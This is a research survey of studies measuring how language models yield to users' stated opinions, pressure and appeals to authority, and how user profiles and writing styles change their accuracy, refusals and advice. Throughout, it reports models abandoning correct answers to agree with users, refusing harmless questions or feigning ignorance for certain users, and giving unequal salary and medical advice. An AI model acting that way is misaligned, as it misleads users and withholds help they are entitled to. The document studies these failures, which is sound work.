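Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's answer 5%. The gap between them, measured as the natural log of their ratio, is log 16, or about 2.8. After the user states an opinion, the probabilities are 50% and 25%, so the gap is log 2, or about 0.7. The opinion reduced the gap by about 2.1, which is less than the original gap, so the answer stays the same. A second model that started at 50% and 25% would flip to the user's answer after the same reduction. Its flip rate would be higher even though the user's opinion affected it no more strongly.

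Yao and colleagues therefore compared suggestions on questions where the gap is similar. They also included a sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it, to control for the effect of added words. They tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether larger models have wider gaps or are swayed less by suggestions. When the user objected to an answer and named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up answers with a wide gap about as often as answers with a narrow one. Base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, but giving way to an objection mostly appeared after post-training.

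By 2025, the effect of size had reversed in at least one benchmark. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) put 17 models under repeated pressure from a user in three scenarios, including debates. Larger models and models trained to reason resisted the pressure better, but alignment tuning, which trains a model to behave as people prefer, made sycophancy worse.

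### Climate claims under pressure

Many questions fall between opinion and plain fact because answering them requires judging how strong the evidence is. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) uses 770 claims from two US National Climate Assessments. The reports' expert authors had labelled each claim as very high, high, medium or low confidence, and the models had to choose the label the experts had assigned.

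The researchers tested 19 models with 0.27 billion to 32 billion parameters under 16 conditions, which combined four amounts of evidence with four kinds of user message: neutral, a stated belief, a sceptical challenge and an appeal to authority. In the appeal to authority, the user says that "multiple researchers" consider the evidence limited and asks for a lower rating. The user always argues for a wrong label from the far end of the scale. For example, if the experts had high confidence, the user argues for low.

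When the models saw only the claim, their accuracy under the appeal to authority did not rise steadily with size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, scored 54.2%, the same as with a neutral message. The 1-billion and 4-billion models fell to 0.0%, and the 12-billion model reached 26.9%. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion model also scored 0.0%, the 7-billion model 7.4% and the 32-billion model 36%. With 770 claims, sampling error is at most about 3.5 points in either direction, so these differences are too large to be due to chance.

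The smallest Gemma model's stability probably doesn't reflect good judgement. The experts assigned high confidence to 53.9% of the claims, so a program that always answered "high" would score 53.9% under every kind of pressure. The model scored 54.2%, or about two more claims correct, which is weak evidence that small models resist pressure. Without this model, the figures above rise or stay level with size in both families. Koneru and colleagues' conclusion does not depend on it, however, because they also report irregular trends when the models saw all the evidence.

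The wording of the messages may explain why several models scored exactly zero. All three pressure messages end with "Please rate it accordingly", so they give an instruction as well as an opinion. A model that obeys the instruction gets every claim wrong, because the user's label is never the right one. Models too weak to follow the instruction avoid a score of zero, and stronger ones may give the evidence priority. This would fit Wei and colleagues' suggestion that instruction tuning leaves models unable to tell a user's opinions from their instructions.

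Some of the change may be reasonable. When a model is given a claim without its evidence, the fact that several researchers doubt the claim is relevant, and a careful person might lower their rating too. The case for calling the change sycophantic is stronger when the model is also given the evidence. The table shows accuracy under the appeal to authority as the experimenters added more of the assessment's text.

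| Model | Claim only | Evidence added | Research gaps added | Experts' confidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

The two models that did worst with the claim alone did best with the full text. For Llama and Gemma, adding evidence made results worse until the last column, and adding a description of what scientists don't yet know made them worse still. The last column adds an explanation of how confident the experts were, often in the exact words of the four labels, so the model could nearly copy the answer. Even so, Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model with a reported figure for this condition, reached only 66.5%.

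Accuracy with a neutral message was no better a guide to stability. Mistral-7B scored 52.9% on claims alone and fell to 4.3% under the appeal to authority, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.8% and fell only to 28.3%. Llama fell further, to 14.7%, under the sceptical challenge. A buyer who tested only one kind of pressure could overrate or underrate these two models. Neutral accuracy is also a poor measure of knowledge in this test, since always answering "high" would score slightly above Mistral-7B's 52.9%.

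The study included Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. For these, Koneru and colleagues focus on how widely each model spreads its probability over the four labels, which they measure with a variance that is zero when all the probability is on one label. The variance was between 0.205 and 0.285 for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning variant and between 0.067 and 0.093 for Qwen2.5-32B. The difference was similar at 14 billion parameters, with 0.196 to 0.284 for the reasoning variant and 0.063 to 0.111 for Qwen2.5-14B.

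Spread and accuracy are separate measures. Gemma-3-4B had a variance of only 0.073 to 0.092 but confidently got every claim wrong under the appeal to authority. The researchers scored the labels directly after the prompt, so the reasoning variants could not write out their reasoning first. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether reasoning helps a model resist a user in normal use.

### Factual questions with 21 wordings

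Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*. They tested 14 open models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 4 Maverick, on about 42,600 trivia and science questions with short, checkable answers. Each model answered each question alone, then with a correct opinion from the user, then with an incorrect one. The opinions came in 21 wordings, which varied features such as the user's certainty, expertise and source.

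All 14 models were most accurate when the user was right and least accurate when the user was wrong. The researchers call the loss rate under an incorrect opinion the "sycophancy rate", and it averaged 19.5%. It generally fell as models grew, with most of the drop between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters and little above that. Only six of the 14 models are below 10 billion, and five of those belong to the Llama 3 and Ministral 3 families. The result is more useful for choosing a model to run on a phone or laptop than for comparing two large models.

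The comparison may understate the advantage of larger models. The loss rate was 43.8% on questions that none of three reference models could answer and 12.2% on questions that all three could answer. A larger model initially gets more of the hard questions right, so more of its correct answers are ones that a user can easily overturn.

When a model's first answer was wrong and the user offered the right one, the model accepted it 52.8% of the time on average. In most model families, larger models tended to accept it more often. When the model and the user were both wrong, the model reached the right answer only 9.6% of the time, and this rate did not change consistently with size.

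Models also lost 4.5% of their correct answers when the user agreed with them, so sycophancy does not explain every lost answer. This figure is a rough baseline for the effect of adding a sentence to the question. Rerunning identical prompts could not provide that baseline because the researchers used a deterministic setting, and five runs on a sample of 268 questions produced the same output every time.

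### How much accuracy explains

Across the 14 models, accuracy and the sycophancy rate had a correlation of −0.73, so accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in sycophancy between models (r² = 0.53). If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.91 to −0.33, and accuracy could account for anywhere from 11% to 83% of the variation. The models come from only four families, which makes the estimate even less certain.

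Seo and colleagues also do not specify which accuracy they used for the correlation. They define it separately for the question alone, the question with a correct opinion, and the question with an incorrect opinion. If the correlation includes accuracy with incorrect opinions, part of it is automatic. Suppose two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly on their own, but one loses 10% of its correct answers when the user is wrong and the other loses 40%. If neither corrects any mistakes, their accuracy with incorrect opinions is 54% and 36%. Averaging these with the question-only results gives 57% and 48%, so the first model looks more accurate only because it is less sycophantic.

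The correlation with question-only accuracy is the one that matters to a buyer. The published figure estimates that correlation only if the researchers used question-only accuracy to calculate it.

Accuracy correlated even more strongly (−0.80) with the rate at which models lost correct answers when the user agreed with those answers. More accurate models may therefore be steadier whatever the user adds, as well as better at resisting wrong opinions. The two loss rates correlated at only 0.51, so a model that is steady in one respect may not be steady in the other.

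### Following opinions and depending on their wording

Seo and colleagues measured how far models followed users' opinions and, separately, how much the wording of an opinion mattered. To measure the effect of wording, they grouped the wordings by theme and took the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy within each group. Qwen3 models had the widest accuracy gap between correct and incorrect opinions but were comparatively insensitive to wording. Mistral and Llama 3 models were the most sensitive to wording.

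How often a model follows a user's wrong answer is different from how much the user's stated confidence affects it. In an invented example, one model answers 40% of questions correctly whether the user is "very sure" or "not very sure" of a wrong answer. Another answers 40% correctly in the first case and 60% in the second. The first model follows users more on average, but the wording makes no difference to its score. A test with only the confident wording would rate the models as equal, while a test with only the hesitant wording would rate the second 20 points higher. Neither trait is the same as stability when someone paraphrases the question itself.

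The strongest wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When the opinion was incorrect, it cut average accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. The next strongest, which attributed the opinion to an expert, cut it by 16 points. The 29-point drop is hard to interpret because X is arguably the right reply to a question about what "we" think, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task. It mattered little whether users called themselves experts, said they would evaluate the reply or begged the model not to disappoint them. Accuracy varied by at most two points within each of these groups.

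### GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 on arithmetic

Whether an older or a newer OpenAI model followed wrong hints more often depended on the set of problems. In an appendix to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 wrong hints on the 100 longest problems in the school mathematics test GSM8K. GPT-3.5 solved 43% of them and never followed the hint. GPT-5.1 solved 76% but followed the hint in 8% of cases. Chang's explanation is that a model needs some ability to construct plausible reasoning from the problem to a wrong answer.

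The difference is eight problems out of 100, from a single run of each model. It is statistically significant, but the plausible range is roughly 4% to 15% for GPT-5.1 and 0% to about 3% for GPT-3.5. The order reversed on a broader, easier set of 500 problems, where GPT-3.5 followed the hint in 68% of cases when asked directly and 87% when asked to reason step by step, while GPT-5.1 followed it in 11.4%.

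However, the two sets don't show the effect of difficulty alone, because GPT-3.5's prompts also differed between them. Both models received the same type of reasoning prompt on the hard problems. GPT-5.1 also received it on the easier ones, but GPT-3.5's results there came from other prompts. The change from 0% to 68% or more may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the problems. On the easier set, GPT-3.5 can be compared more fairly with GPT-4o, because Chang tested both with the same two prompts. GPT-4o followed the hint less often than GPT-3.5 with each prompt, in 44% and 54.5% of cases. All these models differ in training as well as capability, and none of the results isolates the effect of size.

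Chang also asked five models to judge whether the causal reasoning in 304 short cases was valid. After each answer, the user said it might be inaccurate and asked the model to think again.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Correct after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
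| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 87.2% |

When challenged, the two models with the highest initial accuracy abandoned more of their correct answers than GPT-3.5, which had the lowest. GPT-3.5 finished with the highest accuracy because it changed all its wrong answers, and with only two possible answers, each of those changes produced a correct one. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but someone choosing among them by initial accuracy would have picked GPT-4-Turbo, which abandoned more than a third of its correct answers.

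### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in at least four ways that could change the effect of size.

| Study | Questions | Model sizes | User's message | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Opinion | Up to 52B | Biography and view | Agreed more |
| Wei and colleagues | Opinion | 8B to 540B | Biography and view | Agreed more |
| nostalgebraist | Opinion | OpenAI base models | Biography and view | No trend |
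| Hong and colleagues | Three scenarios, including debates | 17 models | Repeated pressure | Resisted better |
| Koneru and colleagues | Strength of evidence | 0.27B to 32B | Demand for a wrong rating | Irregular |
| Seo and colleagues | Fact | 1B to about 400B | Suggested answer | Resisted better, mostly up to 10B |
| Chang | Arithmetic | Undisclosed | Wrong hint | Depended on problems and prompts |

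A larger model may be better at recognising the user's view. On a factual question, it may also know more about the right answer, which could help it resist that view, but it has no such additional knowledge on a political question. This fits the contrast between the results on Wei's opinion questions and Seo's factual ones. It does not fit the results on false sums, where large models knew the answer and still agreed with the user.

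The type of task also matters in comparisons that do not vary size. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that task type explained far more of the variation in how often eight models yielded to the user than model family did. All eight almost always held on to well-established facts. On puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues.

Tests also differ in whether they include questions that the model could not answer correctly on its own. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a correct answer from deferring to the user on a question the model could not answer. The Llama model tested deferred in this way in 41% to 42% of trials and abandoned a correct answer in 23% to 32%. For the GPT model, the figures were 14% to 15% and 17% to 19%. Unlike the loss rate, a score that combines the two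 will favour models that can answer more questions, even if they are no less likely to abandon a correct answer.

The studies cover different ranges of model size, so the same underlying curve could look like a rise, a dip or a plateau depending on the range. Seo and colleagues found most of the improvement below 10 billion parameters, while Wei and colleagues compared only three sizes, starting at 8 billion. Koneru and colleagues tested models as small as 0.27 billion, which may ignore the user because they can barely do the task.

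Koneru and colleagues found that appeals to authority had large effects, whereas Seo and colleagues found that users' claims of their own expertise had little effect. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Koneru's users cite other researchers, and Seo's models also gave considerable weight to outside experts. Koneru's users also ask the model to change its rating, unlike Seo's. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, the pressure tactic explains almost none of the variation in yielding, so tone alone may matter less than whether the message cites a source, gives an instruction or asks the model to reconsider.

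Ulurmak and Kurban list model family and preference data among the factors that may distort apparent trends with scale. Wei and colleagues showed that training can have a strong effect. Ordinary instruction tuning made their models more sycophantic, and brief training on synthetic data made them less so. In Koneru's test with claims alone, the 15-billion-parameter Phi-4 did better under the appeal to authority than the larger Qwen2.5-32B, scoring 44.3% against 36%.

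## Experiments that change who the user says they are

Unlike users who state an opinion, users who mention only their job or country are not arguing for a particular answer, and they give the model no reason to answer a factual question differently. To test whether models do so anyway, several teams have changed only the description of the user or the way the user writes, mostly using questions that have an answer key.

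### Education, English and country

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) ran an early test of this kind on GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They preceded each question with a short biography that signalled the user's education, command of English or country. One biography describes a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Another is written in broken English by Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, so it changes the writing style as well as the identity.

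The experiment behind the table controls for this better because, within each country, the biographies of the more and less educated user have similar wording and identical hobbies. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and a refusal counts as not correct.

| Model | Questions | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
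| GPT-4 | SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus | TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

GPT-4 was the most accurate model without a biography, and its accuracy changed least when one was added. Claude Opus started only 0.6 points behind GPT-4 on SciQ but lost 26 points when the biography described a less educated Iranian user. Llama lost less than that with every biography, although it started seven points behind Claude. The SciQ scores of GPT-4 and Claude without a biography were too close to predict that Claude would lose so much more accuracy.

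GPT-4's SciQ accuracy fell by two to three points with another set of biographies, which described less educated users from the US, Iran and China. Claude's accuracy fell by three to four points for the American users and by 11 to 16 points for the Iranian and Chinese users.

The user's lack of education cannot explain Llama's losses, because its SciQ accuracy fell by 21 points even for the more educated American. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues instead adapted biographies from the web pages of real PhD students, Llama scored slightly higher than it did with no biography. Something in the wording of the other biographies may simply have lowered its accuracy.

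Refusals account for part of Claude's losses. Across both sets of questions, it refused 10.9% of those from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of those without a biography. GPT-4 refused at most 0.2% and Llama at most 2% for any group of users. Claude declined to tell one user when ovulation usually occurs, on the grounds that the question had nothing to do with his interests in fishing, old cars and folk music. It answered the same question correctly for other users. An accuracy score without user context cannot reveal this problem, because the model can answer the questions but refuses some users.

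The three models come from three developers, and only Llama's size is public. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say they cannot conclude whether size affects how much worse a model does for particular users.

### Profiles that match the question and profiles that don't

Akpinar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of factual questions, of 439 to 993 questions each. They asked each question without a profile, with a profile of someone likely to ask it, and with a profile drawn at random from Persona Hub, a large collection of short character descriptions. For a question about where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, the matching profile described someone training to study biological rhythms, and the random one described someone who hoped to become a shipbroker. In the main tests, the system prompt described the model as "an objective question-answering assistant", which should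 have helped it ignore the profile.

Random profiles significantly lowered the accuracy of all six models on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research. Claude Sonnet 3 fell from 40.2% to 18.1%, losing 55% of its baseline accuracy. It lost a similar share (58%) on SimpleQA's obscure questions, but its baseline there was only 12.2%.

Matching profiles raised PubMedQA accuracy for five of the six models, and the increase was significant for three. Sonnet 3 gained the most, reaching 47.6%. These gains may have little to do with who the user is, because the tested models wrote the matching profiles for each question, and a profile could contain technical terms that help a model find the answer.

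Averaging the published accuracies over the five sets gives the following rankings, in which rank 1 is the highest accuracy or the smallest loss.

| Model | Accuracy without profile | Accuracy with random profile | Points lost | Rank by accuracy | Rank by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.3% | 62.9% | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.9% | 61.9% | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62.6% | 60.7% | 1.8 | 3 | 2 |
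| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 52.9% | 49.1% | 3.8 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 50.4% | 38.5% | 11.8 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 45.2% | 43.0% | 2.2 | 6 | 4 |

The three most accurate models also lost the least accuracy, although the differences among them are small. The rank correlation is 0.77, below the 0.89 required for significance with six models. Llama 3.2 is an exception, since it was the least accurate model but lost less than Haiku 3.5 and much less than Sonnet 3. The order is the same whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of each model's accuracy.

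Domain accuracy was a weaker predictor of stability. On PubMedQA, Sonnet 3.5 had the highest baseline accuracy (53.2%) and lost 17% of it, while DeepSeek-R1 started at 45.1% and lost 7%. The rank correlation between baseline accuracy and the share lost was 0.49. These losses are net of any answers that the profiles corrected, so the share of initially correct answers that became wrong is at least as high.

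Size does not explain the order either. Akpinar and colleagues give rough estimates of 20 billion parameters for Haiku 3.5 and 70 billion for Sonnet 3. If these are right, Haiku 3.5, the smaller and newer model, lost about a third as many points as Sonnet 3.

### Refusals and false ignorance

Akpinar and colleagues categorized what went wrong in 2,000 cases where adding a random profile changed whether the answer was correct. One researcher and a language model developed the categories together, and a case can fall into more than one.

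| What the model did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Claimed not to know | 868 |
| Remarked that the question did not fit the user | 565 |
| Withheld information because of the user's supposed intentions | 229 |
| Refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user | 206 |
| Refused a harmless question on ethical grounds | 65 |
| Took on the user's identity | 35 |

In one case, a model named Christopher Cockerell as the inventor of the hovercraft when there was no user profile, but replied that it had no relevant knowledge when the profile described a Colombian swimmer. In another, the user was an orthodontist who asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge. The model replied as if it were the orthodontist and said its knowledge was limited to dentistry.

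Many of these models could state the fact but did not, so more knowledge would not necessarily have helped. An instruction could help, however. Before the main tests, the researchers compared the three Claude models with and without the system prompt about objectivity. Random profiles changed Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on SimpleQA by 22% of its baseline without the prompt and by 0.3% with it. The prompt helped Sonnet 3 much less, reducing the change from 89% to 58%.

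Even with this prompt, Sonnet 3.5's stability depended on which profiles it saw. The researchers also had the tested models write profiles of credulous users, who accept claims without checking, and sceptical users, who demand evidence. Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on SimpleQA was 31.5% without a profile and 31.4% with a random one, so testing only random profiles would have suggested that the model was stable on this set. Its accuracy was 16.0% with a sceptical user's profile and 14.5% with a credulous user's.

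Some extra caution may be justified here, since Sonnet 3.5 answers fewer than a third of these questions correctly for any user. That justification does not apply to Sonnet 3, whose accuracy on ordinary trivia fell from 88% to 49% when the user was credulous. In many cases its response was a lecture on critical thinking instead of an answer.

### Preferences about the form of the answer

People also tell models how they like their answers. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such preferences make models less accurate. The study paired each of 7,208 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday reasoning) with a preference such as "I prefer practical examples to illustrate concepts". The preference can change the explanation but not which option is correct.

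It still changed the chosen option in many cases. When asked how many times a cat can die, a model correctly answered only once. But when the user wanted practical examples, it chose "A cat has nine lives" and illustrated the saying with a cat that escapes several accidents.

The researchers call the loss rate the "breakage rate" and measured it at temperature 0. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from the same developer.

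| Models | Loss rate, smaller model | Loss rate, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 16.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9B and 27B | 10.8% | 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 26.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B, reasoning off | 16.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B, reasoning on | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Larger models did better in the Llama, Gemma and Mistral pairs, and Okite and colleagues conclude that scaling improves robustness. But two of these pairs differ in more than size. The larger Llama is a later release, and Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model while Mistral 7B is dense. When the Qwen3 models answered without first writing out their reasoning, the larger one lost more. With thousands of questions, that three-point gap is unlikely to be sampling error. The two GPT-4.1 models did about equally well.

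Size is a much weaker predictor when the models come from different families. Gemma 2 9B lost 10.8% of its correct answers, a smaller share than Mixtral or the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning off. A 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on output from its reasoning model lost 16.7%. Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size, lost a third as many, so differences in post-training can outweigh a large difference in size.

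Much of the loss in these models may come from adding any personal text to the prompt, whether or not it is relevant to the question. In another test, the models received five preferences unrelated to the question, such as one for vegan skincare. Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.5% of its correct answers, almost the same as with a relevant preference. Mixtral's loss rate also barely changed. Mistral 7B's fell to 20.6%, while the rates for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B rose by a few points. The comparison is imperfect because five preferences add more text than one.

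### Answering first and personalising afterwards

Asking models to reason step by step, showing them good examples or having them criticise their own answers gave mixed results. Okite and colleagues therefore separated answering the question from applying the preference, in a method they call Pref-Aligner. The model first answers the question without seeing the preference. In a second call, the same model receives this answer and the preference, and edits the answer only if the preference is relevant.

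With relevant preferences, the loss rate fell from 5.6% to 1.1% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 10.8% to 3.7% for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B improved less, from 16.8% to 12.5%. Mistral 7B's loss rate rose from 26.3% to 30.9%, so its editing step introduced more errors than the separation prevented.

A low loss rate can also mean that the model no longer personalises its answers. With the method, Qwen3 8B's loss rate fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, but the rate at which it failed to follow the preference rose from 7.2% to 26.1%, so its combined failure rate increased. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the combined rate fell from 9.0% to 6.5%.

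The remedy thus worked best on a model that was already among the most stable. Similarly, brief training against sycophancy had worked only on the larger Flan-PaLM models. Size may affect whether a remedy works even where it poorly predicts how a model behaves without one.

### Writing style

A user's writing style can affect answers even if the user gives no personal details. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite benchmark questions in the style of 1,200 invented people. These combined 100 descriptions, such as a taxi driver or a bird-watcher, with 12 attributes covering age, education, native language, and gender or sexual identity. The rewrites had to keep all the information, and a further check discarded any that no longer contained the answer. As a control, the researchers also had the questions rewritten in standard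 American English.

The experiment used ten open models, from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Llama 4 Scout with 109 billion, on three tasks. CoQA asks questions about a passage, CosmosQA tests common sense, and DS-1000 requires data science code. Depending on the model, the relative gap between the best and worst styles was 27% to 55% on CoQA, 9% to 46% on CosmosQA and 43% to 80% on DS-1000. Relative gaps can look large when a model's baseline is low. For Qwen3 32B, the best and worst quarters of the invented writers differed by five percentage points on CosmosQA (78% to 73%) and six on DS-1000 (18% to 12%).

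Larger models were not more stable. The two largest, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, each varied by more than 45% on CoQA, while five smaller models varied less. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, stayed stable on all three tasks.

The models also all tended to do poorly with the same styles. Fourteen invented writers were in the bottom quarter on all three tasks for at least six of the ten models. Nine had less than a high school education and four were elderly. Their texts had simpler sentences and more expressions of uncertainty. Llama 4 Scout did poorly with nearly all 14, more than either of its predecessors, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Someone who writes in one of these styles would therefore gain little stability by switching to a larger model.

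The ranking of the ten models by accuracy barely changed between styles, so the most accurate model was usually still the best choice, even for users whose style lowered its score. However, models with similar scores could change places. In a simulation on the public DS-1000 leaderboard, a shift of five percentage points moved a model by up to 16 places.

Truong and colleagues stress that their invented writers do not represent how real groups write. The rewriting models may exaggerate how people with little schooling write, so a model that fails on these texts might do better on real ones.

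### Exam questions and salary advice

A model can also give stable answers on an exam but unequal advice. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) compared exam answers and advice from Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B.

Their exam used 100 questions from each of 18 MMLU subjects. Among 720 comparisons between personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant status, five were significant, and only two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could have produced up to 36. The prompt assigned the persona to the model ("You are a female") rather than the user, so this is weaker evidence about users than it seems. With 100 questions per comparison, the test could also have missed small effects.

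In a second experiment, the user said "I am a female" or "I am a male", gave an answer to an MMLU question and asked whether it was correct. There were more significant differences than in the exam, and in all of them the models accepted the answer more often when the user said she was female, even if it was wrong. The researchers suspect that training makes models more agreeable towards groups that are often stereotyped.

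In the third experiment, users named a job they were applying for in Denver and asked what salary to request, so there was no correct answer to score against. Each model answered every version of the prompt 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between users, 111 showed a significant difference. Women often received lower figures than men, and refugees mostly received lower figures than expatriates. When the researchers combined the attributes, a male Asian expatriate received a significantly higher figure than a female Hispanic refugee in 35 of 40 cases.

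The table sets these results beside each model's average accuracy on the eight high school subjects in the exam, without a persona.

| Model | Accuracy on high school subjects | Significant salary differences, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Plus | 85% | 30 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 77% | 21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 74% | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71% | 26 |

Qwen was clearly the most accurate model but had more statistically significant differences than Haiku, the least accurate. These counts are only a rough measure of unequal treatment, because a smaller salary gap is enough for significance when a model's suggestions vary little from run to run.

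The difference between five significant results and 111 cannot be attributed to subject matter alone, because the exam and the salary test also differ in whom the prompt describes, the form of the answer and the number of repetitions. Still, a buyer who used the exam to check for bias would have found almost none in four models that all gave unequal salary advice.

### Size and accuracy as predictors

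The best evidence that larger models are more stable comes from the benchmark of answer preferences, where the larger model had a lower loss rate in four comparisons, a higher rate in one and practically the same rate in another. If size made no difference, the larger model would still do better in at least four of the five clear comparisons about 19% of the time. The five are also not fully independent, because two of them involve Qwen3. The individual gaps are real, but there are too few model families to say how often the pattern holds. The experiments on writing style, which had more models and a wider range of sizes, showed no advantage for larger models.

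Accuracy without a profile was a somewhat better predictor in the two tests that allow a comparison across developers. In both, the most accurate model was also the most stable. Among the other models, the accuracy ranking did not match the stability ranking, and models with nearly equal scores could react to the same user very differently. Refusals are one reason, since a benchmark without user context doesn't measure whether a model will refuse a question it can answer when the user is, for example, a village mechanic.

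The profiles in these tests also differ from most real ones. Few people describe themselves in a paragraph before asking a trivia question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies may exaggerate stereotypes and therefore the results. Real conversation histories spread the same information over many messages. When Weeber and colleagues compared cues, these histories produced fewer differences than explicit statements did.

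The newest models here, such as Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, came out in spring 2025, and results for one release may not hold for the next. Sonnet 3.5, for example, was much steadier than Sonnet 3. Tests scored against an answer key can show that a model withheld a fact from someone, but they can miss differences in advice, which the salary results suggest may be larger. Audits of medical and commercial recommendations test for those differences.

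## Audits of advice and decisions

Medical treatment, complaint handling and product recommendations often allow several defensible outcomes, so auditors compare a model's decisions with each other rather than with an answer key. They give the model the same case many times and change only the details about one person, who may be the subject of the decision, such as a patient described in case notes, or the user asking for advice. Results from the two kinds of audit are not interchangeable, because a patient's age or sex can be clinically relevant, while the user's job usually is not.

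### Labels on patients

Omar and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested nine models on emergency department cases in which only the patient's sociodemographic label changed. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients labelled as high-income. These labels described patients, so the results do not show how the models would treat a user who stated the same identity.

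Young and Matthews found much less when they audited pain management in November 2026. They tested 17 models with 3 billion to 501 billion parameters, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 24 configurations. The models assessed six cases prepared by the researchers, and most also assessed 50 cases written by a clinician for the Q-Pain dataset. Each case appeared with eight patients, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, and the prompt either stated race and sex or implied them through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioids.

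The researchers compared each patient with a White man who had the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests in the whole study. Pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases differed by at most 0.17 points, whereas a change of about two points is clinically important. Six differences remained significant after a weaker correction within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. These came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gpt-oss 120B and the 501-billion-parameter Beam. None came from the four small models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, so larger models did not give more stable answers in this test.

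The evidence on opioids is weaker. The six prepared cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between patients. On Q-Pain, most differences were shown to be within 10 points. But nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid in at least 95% of responses, so other patients could not have been offered one much more often.

Changing the patient altered answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt did. The median difference was half a percentage point, and the largest was 4.2 points. The two rates are comparable only if the seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices, varies in both. When the seed stayed the same and the prompt stated race and sex, Gemma 3 12B changed its opioid decision in 5.7% of pairs of patients. With different seeds, it did so in 19.3% of pairs of patients and 17.9% of pairs of reruns for the same patient.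 Comparing 5.7% with 17.9% would lead to the false conclusion that changing the patient made the model steadier.

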